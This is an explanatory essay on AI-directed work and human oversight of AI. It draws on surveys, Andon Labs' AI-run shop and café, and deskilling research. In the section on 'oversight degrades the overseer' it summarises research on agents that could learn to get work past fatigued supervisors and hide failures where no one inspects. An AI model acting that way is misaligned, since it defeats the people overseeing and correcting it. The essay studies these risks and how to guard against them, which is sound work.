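# AI-directed work and the human ability to check AI

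## How software directs work and what a human check consists of

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do what managers do: assign and schedule work, give instructions, monitor workers, rate them and discipline them. The term grew up around ride-hailing and delivery apps, but banks, transport firms and IT companies now manage ordinary employees this way too. In 2026 a San Francisco start-up went further and put AI agents in charge of a shop and a café with human staff. (An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that pursues a goal over days or weeks with little supervision.)

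The use of software to direct work matters for AI safety because many plans for controlling AI systems rely on a person to notice the system's mistakes and stop it. Someone who takes instructions from software all day may be badly placed to do that. People who have thought about it disagree on whether such work reduces workers' skill at spotting bad instructions, their freedom to refuse them, or neither.

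Definitions of algorithmic management vary in scope. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life, covers any digital technology that fully or partly automates a managerial function, including monitoring. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring separately and limits algorithmic management to software that controls or coordinates the work itself. It divides algorithmic management into algorithmic evaluation, which scores people, and algorithmic direction. Direction, which matters most here, is the use of software to tell workers what to do, in what order, how, and how fast.

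### The forms direction takes

Software directs work most loosely when it only assigns tasks. A dispatch program gives a courier the next delivery, or a queueing program gives a clerk the next claim, and the worker decides how to do it. Under tighter direction, the program also fixes the order of the stops or claims. It can then set the pace too, with an on-screen countdown or an hourly rate that it enforces. In the tightest form, the software also prescribes the method, one movement at a time.

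Warehouse picking by headset combines all four. A synthetic voice gives the picker an aisle and a slot. The picker walks there and reads out a short code printed on the shelf, which lets the software check that the picker is at the right slot. Once the code matches, the voice gives the quantity. The picker can usually send back only a few set phrases, such as one reporting that the slot is empty.

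A directed worker is someone who gets their tasks from software and has to do something unusual not to comply. A person who uses software as a tool, by contrast, decides when to consult it and can ignore its answer. A worker can be in both positions in the same job. For example, a radiologist who asks a program for a second opinion on a scan is using a tool, but if another program decides which scans she reads and in what order, it is directing that part of her work.

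Most studies of skill and error cover people who use software as a tool. These are often not the people whom software directs, which limits how far the evidence applies. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that 30% of EU workers had used AI tools for work in the past year. The share was over a third in white-collar occupations and 6% in elementary occupations, such as cleaning and labouring.

### How common it is

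Three recent surveys count different things. Eurofound's figures come from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey and cover only employees, so they exclude the self-employed couriers and drivers with whom the subject began. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues report on AIM-WORK, a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries and published the results in 2025.

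| Survey | Whom it counts | What they report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofound | EU employees | A computer program monitors their performance | 19% |
| | | A computer program allocates their tasks | 18% |
| | | A computer program determines their working hours | 10% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | EU workers | Their working time is allocated automatically | 24% |
| | | Algorithmic direction together with digital monitoring of their location | about 7% |
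| | | Every form of monitoring and algorithmic management at once | about 2% |
| OECD | Firms | They use at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff | 90% in the US, 79% on average in four European countries, 40% in Japan |

The OECD's figures are so high because it counts any firm that uses even one such program on anyone. The gap between 10% and 24% for working time is harder to explain. Some of it probably comes from wording. "Allocated automatically" can describe a program that drafts a rota for a manager to approve, while "determines" suggests that the program makes the final decision. Including people who are not employees may account for some of the rest.

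None of these numbers measures how tightly the software directs workers. The 18% whose tasks a program allocates could include a clerk who takes claims from a queue but otherwise decides how to work, as well as the picker with the headset. Eurofound found algorithmic management most common among clerical workers, technicians, and plant and machine operators, so much of it happens at desks. The 7% in AIM-WORK who are directed by software that also tracks their location are closer to the picker's situation. They work mostly in mining, transport and logistics, and they report less autonomy than others. If a single figure must represent closely directed work in the EU, 7% is more defensible than 18% or 24%, though it doesn't show whether the software prescribes how workers do their tasks.

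### A shop and a café under AI managers

All these workplaces still have a human manager behind the software. Andon Labs, founded in 2023, set out to see what happens when an AI agent takes that manager's place. Brooks (2026) reports in *The barista is human* that the company describes its business as "stress-testing" agents by giving them "real tools and real money".

Its shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 under an agent named Luna, which runs on a version of Anthropic's Claude. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company leased the shop for three years and instructed Luna to run a profitable business there, with a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access. Luna chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired staff after telephone interviews, some lasting five minutes. Luna monitors the shop through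 security cameras and deals with people by email and telephone.

The café opened in Stockholm the same month under Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. Brooks reports that Andon Labs told Mona to run the place profitably, be friendly and work out the operational details itself. Mona obtained the permits, hired the baristas, signed up suppliers and now messages the staff on Slack, often outside their working hours. The café started with a little over $21,000 and had less than $5,000 left by 11 May. Six months later it was still losing money. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that on most days it logged fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

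Two features of the experiments limit what we can learn from them about directed work in general. First, the agents direct their staff lightly. Mona decides what the café stocks, but the baristas brew the coffee and serve the customers. In Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI*, an employee of the San Francisco shop calls the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and his boss "a damn near non-entity". Second, the shop's staff are unusually secure. Andon Labs employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and Fortune (2026) quotes its promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". People in that position can contradict the software with little risk, so fear of the boss is an unlikely explanation if they let a fault through.

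### The eggs, and the four steps of a check

In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Andon Labs' own account of what followed. When the staff told Mona that they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff answered that the eggs would probably explode.

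The two faulty instructions in this story are the order and the suggestion about the oven. From here on, a faulty instruction means one that is mistaken, harmful or unlawful, whether or not the worker can see that it is. In dealing with these two, the baristas noticed something, judged it wrong, objected, and got a response. Each of these four steps requires something different.

To notice a mistake, a worker has to see it, have some attention to spare, and know roughly what is normal. Ten dozen eggs on a café counter are easy to notice, but a wrong digit in a dosage or part number is much harder to catch on a screen with a countdown running.

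Judging an agent's suggestion takes knowledge of the work. The baristas knew that an egg in its shell can burst when it heats fast, and they had learned that in other kitchens or at home, not from Mona. A newcomer who had learned kitchen work only by following an agent's messages might have lacked the knowledge to question the suggestion, and much of the argument about skill depends on how common such newcomers will become.

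Judgement also has to work in both directions, since a worker who objects to everything will catch every fault and bring the place to a halt. An objection to an instruction that was in fact sound is a false alarm. Psychologists separate the ability to tell faulty from sound from the readiness to object with a measure called sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of faulty instructions to which the worker objects, and F is the share of sound ones. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, and d′ is z(H) minus z(F). Suppose one worker objects to 80% of faulty instructions and 20% of sound ones. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. A colleague who objects to 50% of faulty instructions and 5% of sound ones has a d′ of 0 − (−1.64), or 1.64. The two can tell good instructions from bad almost equally well, but he lets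 through half the faulty ones and she lets through a fifth. An employer who punished objections could make her object as rarely as he does without changing her skill. A count of missed faults alone therefore cannot show whether workers have lost ability or have become less willing to object.

The next step, refusing or reporting, depends on a worker's discretion, meaning their freedom to decide how, when or whether to do a task. The worker also needs a channel, time to use it, and some assurance that they won't suffer too much for speaking up. The oven suggestion needed a barista to carry it out, so the baristas' refusal was enough to stop it, at least until the software found someone more willing. Mona sent the egg order directly to the supplier, and the eggs had arrived by the time the staff could object, so they could only report the order.

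A worker's report has no effect until someone acts on it, which the worker cannot control. The recipient must have the authority to change the instruction, understand the objection, and act in time. It also helps if the correction lasts.

A check succeeds only if all four steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the one before it has, the whole check succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If one step's success rate drops to two in ten while the others stay the same, the total falls to about 15%. These numbers are invented, but they show why training workers to spot errors may achieve little in a firm that ignores reports, and why a right to refuse is of little use to someone who cannot tell what to refuse.

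### What got past the staff

The human check on the café's purchasing kept failing at its last step. Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk for a tiny café. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas saw the mistakes and put the goods on a shelf in view of customers, which they named the Hall of Shame. One of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, told Euronews (2026) that he had made it for Mona "as a present". The shelf showed the mistakes to customers but did not report them to whoever could change the orders.

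Telling Mona might not have helped for long. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that the problem probably came from the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, the agent has no record of placing it. A barista's complaint about that order would presumably drop out the same way, whereas a human manager who ignored the complaint would still remember it.

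People outside the business were the first to see some of Mona's other mistakes. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent it back. Mona also often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to undo its mistakes. Willison objects that people who never agreed to take part were doing the checking, and argues that Andon Labs should have a human approve any outgoing action that affects others. His objection is stronger in the case of the sketch, because the baristas worked on that street and could have corrected the drawing in a minute if they had seen it.

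In San Francisco, Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on the shop floor. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking someone to come in. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy a pair of mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could see the problem but, The Next Web reports, could not accept cash, card or any payment app because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then exchanged emails with the agent for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

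The researchers themselves stepped in over an employee who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would bring a formal written warning, but had then lost track of it. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs prompted Luna to conduct "a deep memory search" for the policy and to consider whether the employee was a good fit. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismiss the employee only after more prompting. People at the lab then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Press reports presented this as the first firing of a human by an AI boss, but humans did much to steer the decision. The case is still a useful example of checking. Luna had failed to apply its own policy, so workers on the shop floor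 had no instruction to refuse. The correction came from people above Luna, who could compare its conduct with its own rules.

Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, which the agent Luna wrote and which is therefore not an independent account, says that Luna makes most decisions without human input and asks "the Board" for help when it meets a broken tool, a missing capability or a strategic uncertainty. This arrangement catches only the problems that Luna recognises, and it did not recognise the toilet seat covers or the forgotten policy as problems.

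### Faults a worker can see and faults a worker cannot

Any competent person in the right place could have noticed some of these mistakes, such as the eggs that did not suit the kitchen. Such a fault is locally visible because the instruction conflicts with something the worker can perceive or already knows. More experienced workers notice more of these conflicts.

Workers can't detect some other faults because the instruction looks sound by itself but conflicts with other instructions or with facts they can't see. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026) reports that Mona told a barista to expect an event for 150 people that nobody had planned. This Ukrainian news item deserves some caution, since it gets at least one detail of the kitchen wrong. Cafés do host events, so only someone with access to the bookings could have found the error. On some days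 Mona also missed the bakery's ordering deadline, and the baristas learned of it when there was no bread and they had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Larger workplaces have more room for hidden faults, because each person sees a smaller part of the whole. A loader instructed through a headset to put twelve cases on a pallet can see that the pallet is leaning, but not that the lorry is already at its weight limit because of what three colleagues loaded at another door. Experience with pallets will not help him detect this, and a guaranteed right to refuse will not help because he has no reason to use it. The same would hold if a system, through error or by design, split a harmful job into pieces that each looked ordinary.

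Whether workers can see a fault depends partly on what the employer chooses to show them. The egg order would have been easy to catch if Mona had posted it on Slack before paying and said what the eggs were for. If the message about the event had included a booking reference, the barista could have looked it up. When software sends instructions one at a time and without reasons, even workers with ample skill and freedom lose the chance to catch such faults.

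## The view that following instructions destroys the skill to check them

The baristas in Stockholm could reject Mona's idea about the oven because they already knew how eggs behave. Some people think that workers who follow instructions for long enough lose this kind of knowledge, and that newcomers never pick it up. Economists, an engineer, a Marxist and a psychologist each supplied part of the argument, most of them long before software managed anyone. In its strongest form it runs:

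1. When software directs work, the software makes the plan and the worker only carries it out.
2. People learn to plan by making plans and seeing how they turn out, and they get worse at it when they stop.
3. Directed workers therefore lose the ability to plan, or never gain it.
4. Telling a faulty plan from a sound one takes the same ability as making one.
5. Directed workers therefore cannot tell faulty instructions from sound ones.

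Because the argument is about ability, it predicts a fall in sensitivity (d′), not just fewer objections. If a worker objects to 80% of faulty instructions and 20% of sound ones, and after five years on a headset objects to 60% and 40%, her d′ has fallen from 1.68 to 0.51.

### Who makes the plan

Employers had a reason to separate planning from doing long before they had software. Babbage, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, pointed out in 1832 that dividing a job into parts lets an employer buy exactly the skill each part needs. A man who can earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles should not spend his time turning a wheel, which someone else will do for sixpence. The same goes for mental work, where a mathematician should not do simple sums. But this division leaves the worker with a narrower range of skills. Watchmaking had 102 branches, and a boy apprenticed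 to one could not work in another without further teaching.

The American engineer Frederick Taylor treated planning as another part of the work that an employer could split off. In *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he wanted managers to collect what workmen knew about their trades, reduce it to rules, and write out each man's task at least a day ahead. The instructions specified what to do, how to do it and exactly how long to take, much as the strictest algorithmic direction does now. At the Bethlehem Steel Company, one of Taylor's men told a labourer whom Taylor calls Schmidt when to lift, walk and rest, and allowed "no back talk". Schmidt's gang had been loading 12½ tons of pig iron per man each day, and Taylor set him to load 47.

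Machinists had much more planning to lose than Schmidt, who probably had little. Harry Braverman writes in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that a machinist at a lathe used to choose the shape of the tool, the depth of the cut and the speed of the machine, among other things. Taylor identified twelve such variables and studied them for 26 years, in at least 30,000 tests. He put the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each job, and his machinists then had to follow it instead of their own experience.

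Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. He preferred that phrase to "mental and manual labour" because employers can divide office work in the same way, with a few people designing a procedure and many carrying it out. He argued that the separation gives employers more control and cheaper labour. He quoted Taylor's remark that the system would not reach its full possibilities until men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines. Critics dispute how widely employers separated the two.

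Taylor gave two incompatible reasons why workers should not do the planning. In his book, he wrote that the man best suited to a job is incapable of understanding the science behind it, because he lacks the education or the mental capacity. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives that many workmen were just as capable of developing that science as their managers, but had neither the time nor the money for experiments. If the book is right, workers could never have checked the plan, so they lose no skill when managers take it over. The deskilling argument needs the explanation he gave the committee, in which workers do not know the plan because of how the employer has arranged the work.

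The software makes the plan for a picker with a headset, almost by definition. This is much less true for a clerk who takes claims from a queue and decides each one herself, or for the baristas, who brew the coffee without Mona's help. The argument therefore covers only some of the people who work under algorithmic management.

### Why planning takes practice

Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), thought that most people's ordinary work forms their understanding. In his view, a man who spends his life on a few simple operations meets no difficulties that he has to think his way out of, so he loses the habit of doing so. He becomes unable to judge soundly even many of the ordinary duties of private life. The economist West, in *Economica*, contrasted this passage with the favourable view of the division of labour that opens Smith's book.

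Smith's passage supports less of the argument than its admirers suppose. He says the worker gains dexterity in his own trade at the expense of his intellectual, social and martial virtues. Such a worker might judge his country's interests poorly but still be able to recognize a badly made pin.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a more specific account of how the loss happens. She wrote about operators in automated process plants, who watch the controls and take over when something goes wrong. These operators supervise a machine and do not take orders from it, but her reasoning about memory and practice applies more widely. People retrieve knowledge from long-term memory less efficiently when they seldom use it, and they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice mostly fails, since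 students have no framework to fit it into and soon forget it.

Her example of manual control shows how losing a skill can lead someone to miss faults. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. An operator who has only watched for years may become inexperienced again. If the process starts to swing after he takes over, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his adjustment.

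Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Making an operator who only monitors the plant keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She comes closest to discussing directed work in a few remarks on computers that give instructions. She thought that if an operator acts only as a transducer, a device that turns a signal into an action, the employer might as well install a more reliable one. Someone following a computer's advice reacts more slowly and "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". She found it ironic that employers trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply the intelligence when the instructions didn't cover a situation.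 Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* gives a current equivalent, a clinician who is working as a thermometer when an agent merely prompts them to check for a fever.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that reasons from a handful of earlier studies, and Bainbridge hedges the claim the argument most depends on. She reports only "some concern" that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Because the review relied on published cases, it is hard to know how common the ironies are.

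### When people defer to an expert system

In the 1980s large accounting firms invested in expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, and a decade later they had all but abandoned them. Two accounting researchers, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, tried to explain why. Their theory of technology dominance (1998) predicts when professionals will rely on such a system and what happens to their judgement if they do. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, restate it with this formula:

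reliance = f(task expertise, task complexity, familiarity, cognitive congruence)

Reliance here means how much people let the system's workings and output shape their own decisions. Novices rely on the system heavily, but less as they gain experience. More experienced people rely on it more when the task is complex, and more still if they also know the system and its reasoning matches how they think an expert would reason, which is called cognitive congruence.

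Whether reliance improves decisions depends on the user's expertise. An expert can treat the system as an "electronic colleague", add her own knowledge and disagree with it. Novices are the most inclined to defer to the system, but they don't know enough to judge whether its answers are reasonable. The theory predicts that, over the long run, users lose skill and the profession's knowledge stops growing, because its members no longer discuss how to do the work better.

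The 2022 version adds that novices put their effort into completing the system's steps and think less about the decision itself. They learn surface features of each case, miss the underlying structure, and overestimate what they know. Restrictive systems, which lead the user through a fixed sequence, make these problems worse. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) compared auditors using one such system to factory workers on an assembly line, which is the theory's closest parallel to directed work.

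The theory still needs some adjustment to fit a picker, because it was built for professionals who have some say in how far they rely on the software, and he has almost none. The four conditions for reliance therefore matter little in his case, but the predicted harm should apply to him too if his job required some judgement to begin with. The theory also does not claim that following software always destroys skill. Sutton and colleagues expect much less damage from systems that show their reasoning and require the user to contribute, and they expect novices to learn more from systems that reveal the patterns behind a case.

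### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Deskilling can mean that a worker loses a skill she had, or that an employer redesigns a job to require less skill. A newcomer may instead never acquire the skills the job used to teach, because the software supplies them. This may do more harm in the end because it is hard to detect.

An employer can detect the loss of an existing skill by testing the same person before and after a period of following instructions, though the loss may take years to appear. Employers sometimes discover such a loss by accident. Sutton and colleagues describe a corporate finance department that switched off its tax software after a few years and found that its staff could no longer do the work.

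A newcomer has no earlier skill to compare with. Babbage's watchmaking apprentice had never learned the other 101 branches of the trade, so he could not have forgotten them. Writing about medical trainees in *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) use "never-skilling" for a competence that should have formed but didn't. They distinguish it from "mis-skilling", in which a trainee acquires a flawed competence that looks like real learning.

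Suppose a veteran's d′ falls from 1.7 to 0.5 while a newcomer's rises from zero to 0.5 and stays there. They now detect faults equally badly, but the newcomer's record shows only progress. Her output may also be excellent, as long as the software is usually right. Her employer could see what she has missed only by comparing her with someone who learned the job without the software. Once a whole trade trains on it, there may be no such person left. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes this gap as invisible until a new problem calls for judgement that nobody in the organisation has had to develop. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a similar future, in which people can hand work to AI but cannot accurately judge the result.

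A firm that tests its human checks soon after introducing software that directs the work will be testing people who learned the work without it, so any loss of skill can stay hidden for years. Ordinary performance figures may not reveal it either. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists who used a planning program as a tool. The specialists complained that their intuition was rusting, while planning became 15% faster.

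This makes the view hard to test, because its supporters could take a lack of visible decline as confirmation. The view is worth believing only if it makes a prediction that could turn out false. One such prediction is that newcomers trained to follow instructions will catch fewer planted faults than newcomers trained to plan, when both groups raise false alarms at the same rate. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the field evidence for AI-related skill loss so far consists of one contested colonoscopy study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

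### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

In the most recent version of the argument, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising an AI agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires. The agent repeatedly asks the user for permission to act, and it produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. The user begins to approve actions without looking closely, which the paper calls approval fatigue. The user also stops doing the underlying work, so the knowledge needed to evaluate a plan fades, as Bainbridge predicted. People who use agents from the start may never acquire that knowledge.

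Training can create a new feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by whether users approve of what they do. A tired supervisor is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favor similar summaries, which invite even less scrutiny. The control systems in Bainbridge's plants did not change as the operators' skills declined, but an agent trained this way could become better at getting its work past its supervisors. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what a supervisor won't inspect could confine its failures to those places. They call the loop "potential" and do not measure it.

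The same thing could happen with directed workers if a company trained its manager agent on how often staff objected. Silence would then count as approval, even when the workers had no idea how to judge the instruction.

The paper also casts doubt on whether the people who supervise an agent will catch mistakes that shop-floor workers miss. At Andon Market, people above Luna noticed that the agent had forgotten its attendance policy, but a firm cannot count on this if the work of supervising agents also wears people down.

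Mitchell and colleagues dispute the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. They concede that better explanations would help, but say that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and do nothing about long approval sessions. They also dispute the expectation that better-aligned models will make supervision unnecessary, because it assumes advances nobody has demonstrated and because training on human preferences depends on the same worn-down judges.

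Their remedies include having supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's, and making them do the task regularly without AI. Employers could also plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether supervisors catch them. Canaries would partly solve the problem of measuring newcomers' skill, because they test how well someone detects faults today and require no earlier record. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Employers who use canaries should therefore count false alarms as well as missed canaries.

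The paper's weak point is that it treats fatigue and lost skill as parts of one decline. Someone who approves carelessly at the end of a long session may be alert again the next morning, and the paper itself recommends breaks and rotation, but breaks will not restore knowledge that has faded over years. Some of the paper's evidence concerns lapses of attention and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice and miss problems it does not flag. This evidence is a good reason to worry about supervision, but it does not show that supervisors have lost the ability to tell good plans from bad.

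### Whether judging a plan takes the skill of making one

The claim most open to doubt is that judging a plan takes the same ability as making one. Braverman links the two in his account of the crafts, where a craftsman served an apprenticeship of three to seven years and became the best judge of how to apply his trade to a particular problem. But people can often judge what they could not have produced. The baristas did not need to know how to run a café's purchasing to see that eggs were useless without a stove.

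A French project of the 1790s shows how far checking can be separated from skill. The engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of a huge set of mathematical tables by dividing the labour as a pin factory does. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into numerical procedures, and between sixty and eighty people did the adding and subtracting. Nine in ten of them knew no other arithmetic, yet they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. The second group could verify the results without redoing all the work, so checking took less labour than calculating. But the people who did the adding and subtracting could hardly have noticed if the mathematicians had chosen a wrong formula.

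Bainbridge's paper also contains evidence on both sides. She cites research in which simple pictures were enough to train people to detect faults visible in the steady appearance of a control panel. Trainees needed a simulator that behaved like the plant to learn to detect faults that show only as a change over time. Training people to recognise known faults did not prepare them for unknown ones or teach them what to do about a fault they had found.

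False alarms are another reason to think that planning skill matters. Suppose the headset sends a picker to the far end of the warehouse, back to the start, and then to the far end again, all for one order. The route may be a mistake, or it may be meant to put the heavy cases at the bottom of the pallet. Someone who has planned routes knows to check the weights, but someone who has only followed them can't tell the faulty routes from the sound ones and can only object to every odd route or to none.

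However, planning skill may not be enough to check a computer's decisions. Bainbridge observed that employers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then ask a person to check those decisions. Even a practised planner can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, because she cannot follow the computer's reasoning at the speed it works.

The argument is therefore weak for faults that anyone can see, like the eggs, and for faults hidden from the worker altogether, like the overloaded lorry. Losing planning skill matters most when a worker has all the facts but could spot the fault only if she knew why plans normally take the form they do.

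## The view that directed work preserves or spreads skill

Other researchers doubt that following instructions makes workers lose much skill, and some think it gives skill to people who had little. Their theories differ. Sociologists answered Braverman with figures for the whole workforce, the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff argued that a computer can reveal a process as well as run it, and three economists now argue that AI could extend workers' expertise. Most accept that software can take over the planning, but deny that the worker must then end up knowing less.

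Nearly all their evidence comes from whole occupations or from people who use software as a tool. The main exceptions are bill collectors Zuboff interviewed around 1980 and sales agents whose software chose their customers.

### Skill in a job and skill in the economy

The skill that work requires can change because jobs change or because people move between jobs. Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, argued that research had failed to settle the deskilling question partly because it did not measure the two separately. Suppose four-fifths of workers hold jobs that need 2 units of skill and one-fifth hold jobs that need 6, an average of 2.8. Employers then cut the skill each job needs by half a unit, while the higher-skill jobs grow to half of all employment. The average rises to 3.5, although every job needs less skill than before.

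Spenner found that studies of the whole economy showed little net change in skill in recent years, while case studies showed sharp rises and falls. Braverman could therefore have been right about machinists even if his claim did not hold for workers in general. Attewell's *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987) criticised Braverman's theory, evidence and methods, with particular attention to the computerisation of clerical work. Clerical work is a useful test because much of today's algorithmic management applies to desk work.

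*Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production* (Adler, 2004) makes a Marxist case for this view. Between 1900 and 2000, professional and technical workers grew from 4% to 16% of the US workforce, while operatives and labourers outside farming fell from 26% to 12% and farming fell from 38% to 4%. Braverman had objected that such figures ignore how much farm workers know. But even with farming excluded, operatives and labourers fell from about two-fifths of workers to about an eighth.

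Using craft work as the baseline makes past work look more skilled than it was, since the same figures show that craftsmen and foremen made up only 11% of American workers in 1900. A picker with a headset has lost a great deal compared with a machinist who chose his own tools and speeds, but may have lost nothing compared with Schmidt, who loaded pig iron. Adler thinks that people who measure skill by autonomy are nostalgic for the independent craftsman and overlook what replaced his autonomy, such as the ability to coordinate with many other people.

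These averages are weak evidence of whether people can check AI, because each check happens in a particular job. If a country gains engineers while its warehouse pickers forget how to plan a route, nobody on the warehouse floor can spot a bad one. The averages can also hide losses in particular groups. Kunst, in *Deskilling among manufacturing production workers*, used data from more than 150 countries and found worldwide deskilling in this group since the 1950s. Vallas (1990), in *The Concept of Skill*, judged the research equivocal when most theorists were dismissing deskilling. The historical reply is strong against the claim that capitalism makes workers in general less skilled, but it does not settle the narrower claim about directed jobs.

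### A factory where workers wrote the instructions

Adler's best evidence on that narrower claim comes from NUMMI, a Californian car plant that General Motors and Toyota owned jointly. It took over a GM factory in 1983 with almost all the old workforce. Every job had one standard method, as Taylor advocated, but the workers timed the jobs, compared methods and wrote the standard themselves. New hires received more than 250 hours of training in their first six months, compared with 42 for a typical new hire at the big American carmakers. Workers could also stop production when something went wrong.

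One worker told Adler that when everyone does a job the same way, it is easy to find the source of a quality problem. This is a good argument that standard methods can help people check work. If sound work always looks alike, faulty work stands out, and a worker can catch more of it without raising more false alarms.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* presents Adler and his colleague Cole's case for NUMMI over Uddevalla, a Swedish plant organised more like a craft workshop. NUMMI needed 21 hours to build a car, while Uddevalla needed 40. Adler and Cole granted that Uddevalla's workers learned an impressive amount individually, but thought the plant had no good way to turn that learning into better performance.

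A picker with a headset follows a standard method, as NUMMI's workers did, but nobody on the warehouse floor wrote it, and the picker usually has no way to propose a better one. Adler's evidence also comes largely from interviews, and he describes his chapter's argument as assertion rather than demonstration. NUMMI shows that people can follow detailed instructions and still understand them, at least when they helped write them.

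### Automating and informating

Unlike older machines, computers produce information about the work while they do it. *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (Zuboff, 1988) describes the choice this gives employers. They can use a computer to automate, that is, to do what a person did, with more continuity and control. They can also use it to "informate", Zuboff's word for turning workplace events into information that people can see and share.

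Crowston and Bolici's *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* retells one of her cases, in which automation gave production workers at a paper mill a larger role. Each worker had handled a single function before, but could now control more than one, and the workers took over some of their managers' work.

Work of this kind needs a different skill. Zuboff found that experienced operators had learned by handling materials and equipment, and could rarely put what they knew into words. At a screen, they had to reason explicitly about what the numbers meant. She called the new abilities "intellective skills" and did not expect them to develop unaided. She thought that if an employer used computers only to deskill workers, they were unlikely to develop critical judgement at the screen and would need retraining to regain it.

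Informating could help workers catch faults that even a craftsman would miss. If the loader's headset also gave him the total weight on the lorry, he could catch the overloading with very little training. For some faults, a directed worker with good information may be a better check than an undirected worker without it.

*Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) had already described workers whose employer had only automated. A chain of discount stores gave its bill collectors a new computer that chose each account for them. Gerry Alvarez, who had more than ten years in the job, had been proud of knowing his accounts and how to get each customer to pay. Now the accounts came too fast for him to know any of them well. Some collectors kept up by recording work they had not done, and their managers saw high productivity figures that the monthly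 revenue did not match.

She explains that users find it hard to challenge a computer's information if they don't know how it was generated, especially when they have no experience of their own to compare it with. A bank manager told her that new staff had never seen the manual procedures and so understood the business less well. A data analyst, by contrast, repeated the computer's calculations by hand, which took a lot of extra time.

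The hopeful half of Shoshana Zuboff's theory describes what employers could do, but many didn't do it. In an essay for the book's twentieth anniversary, quoted at length on her website, Jannis Kallinikos of the London School of Economics called the outcome "rather disappointing". He thought elites who wanted control had used automation to undo the promise of a more open workplace.

### When instructions teach

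Software can also pass on what the best workers know. Crowston and Bolici, who study information systems and organisations, asked when this makes experience less important and when it makes it more so. Their model has four elements: the person, the system, its output and the task. It follows them through four steps, which Alvarez's job illustrates well. (A call-handling job suits the model better than picking, because Crowston and Bolici limit it to work with information.)

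| Step | What matters in the model | Alvarez's job |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use the system | Whether the worker can decline | He cannot |
| Giving it an input | Whether the worker frames the question | The account files supply the input |
| Assessing the output | How much knowledge it takes to judge or improve the result | He gets one account at a time and cannot compare it with the others |
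| Using the result | How the person and the system divide the task | He makes the call himself, with little time for it |

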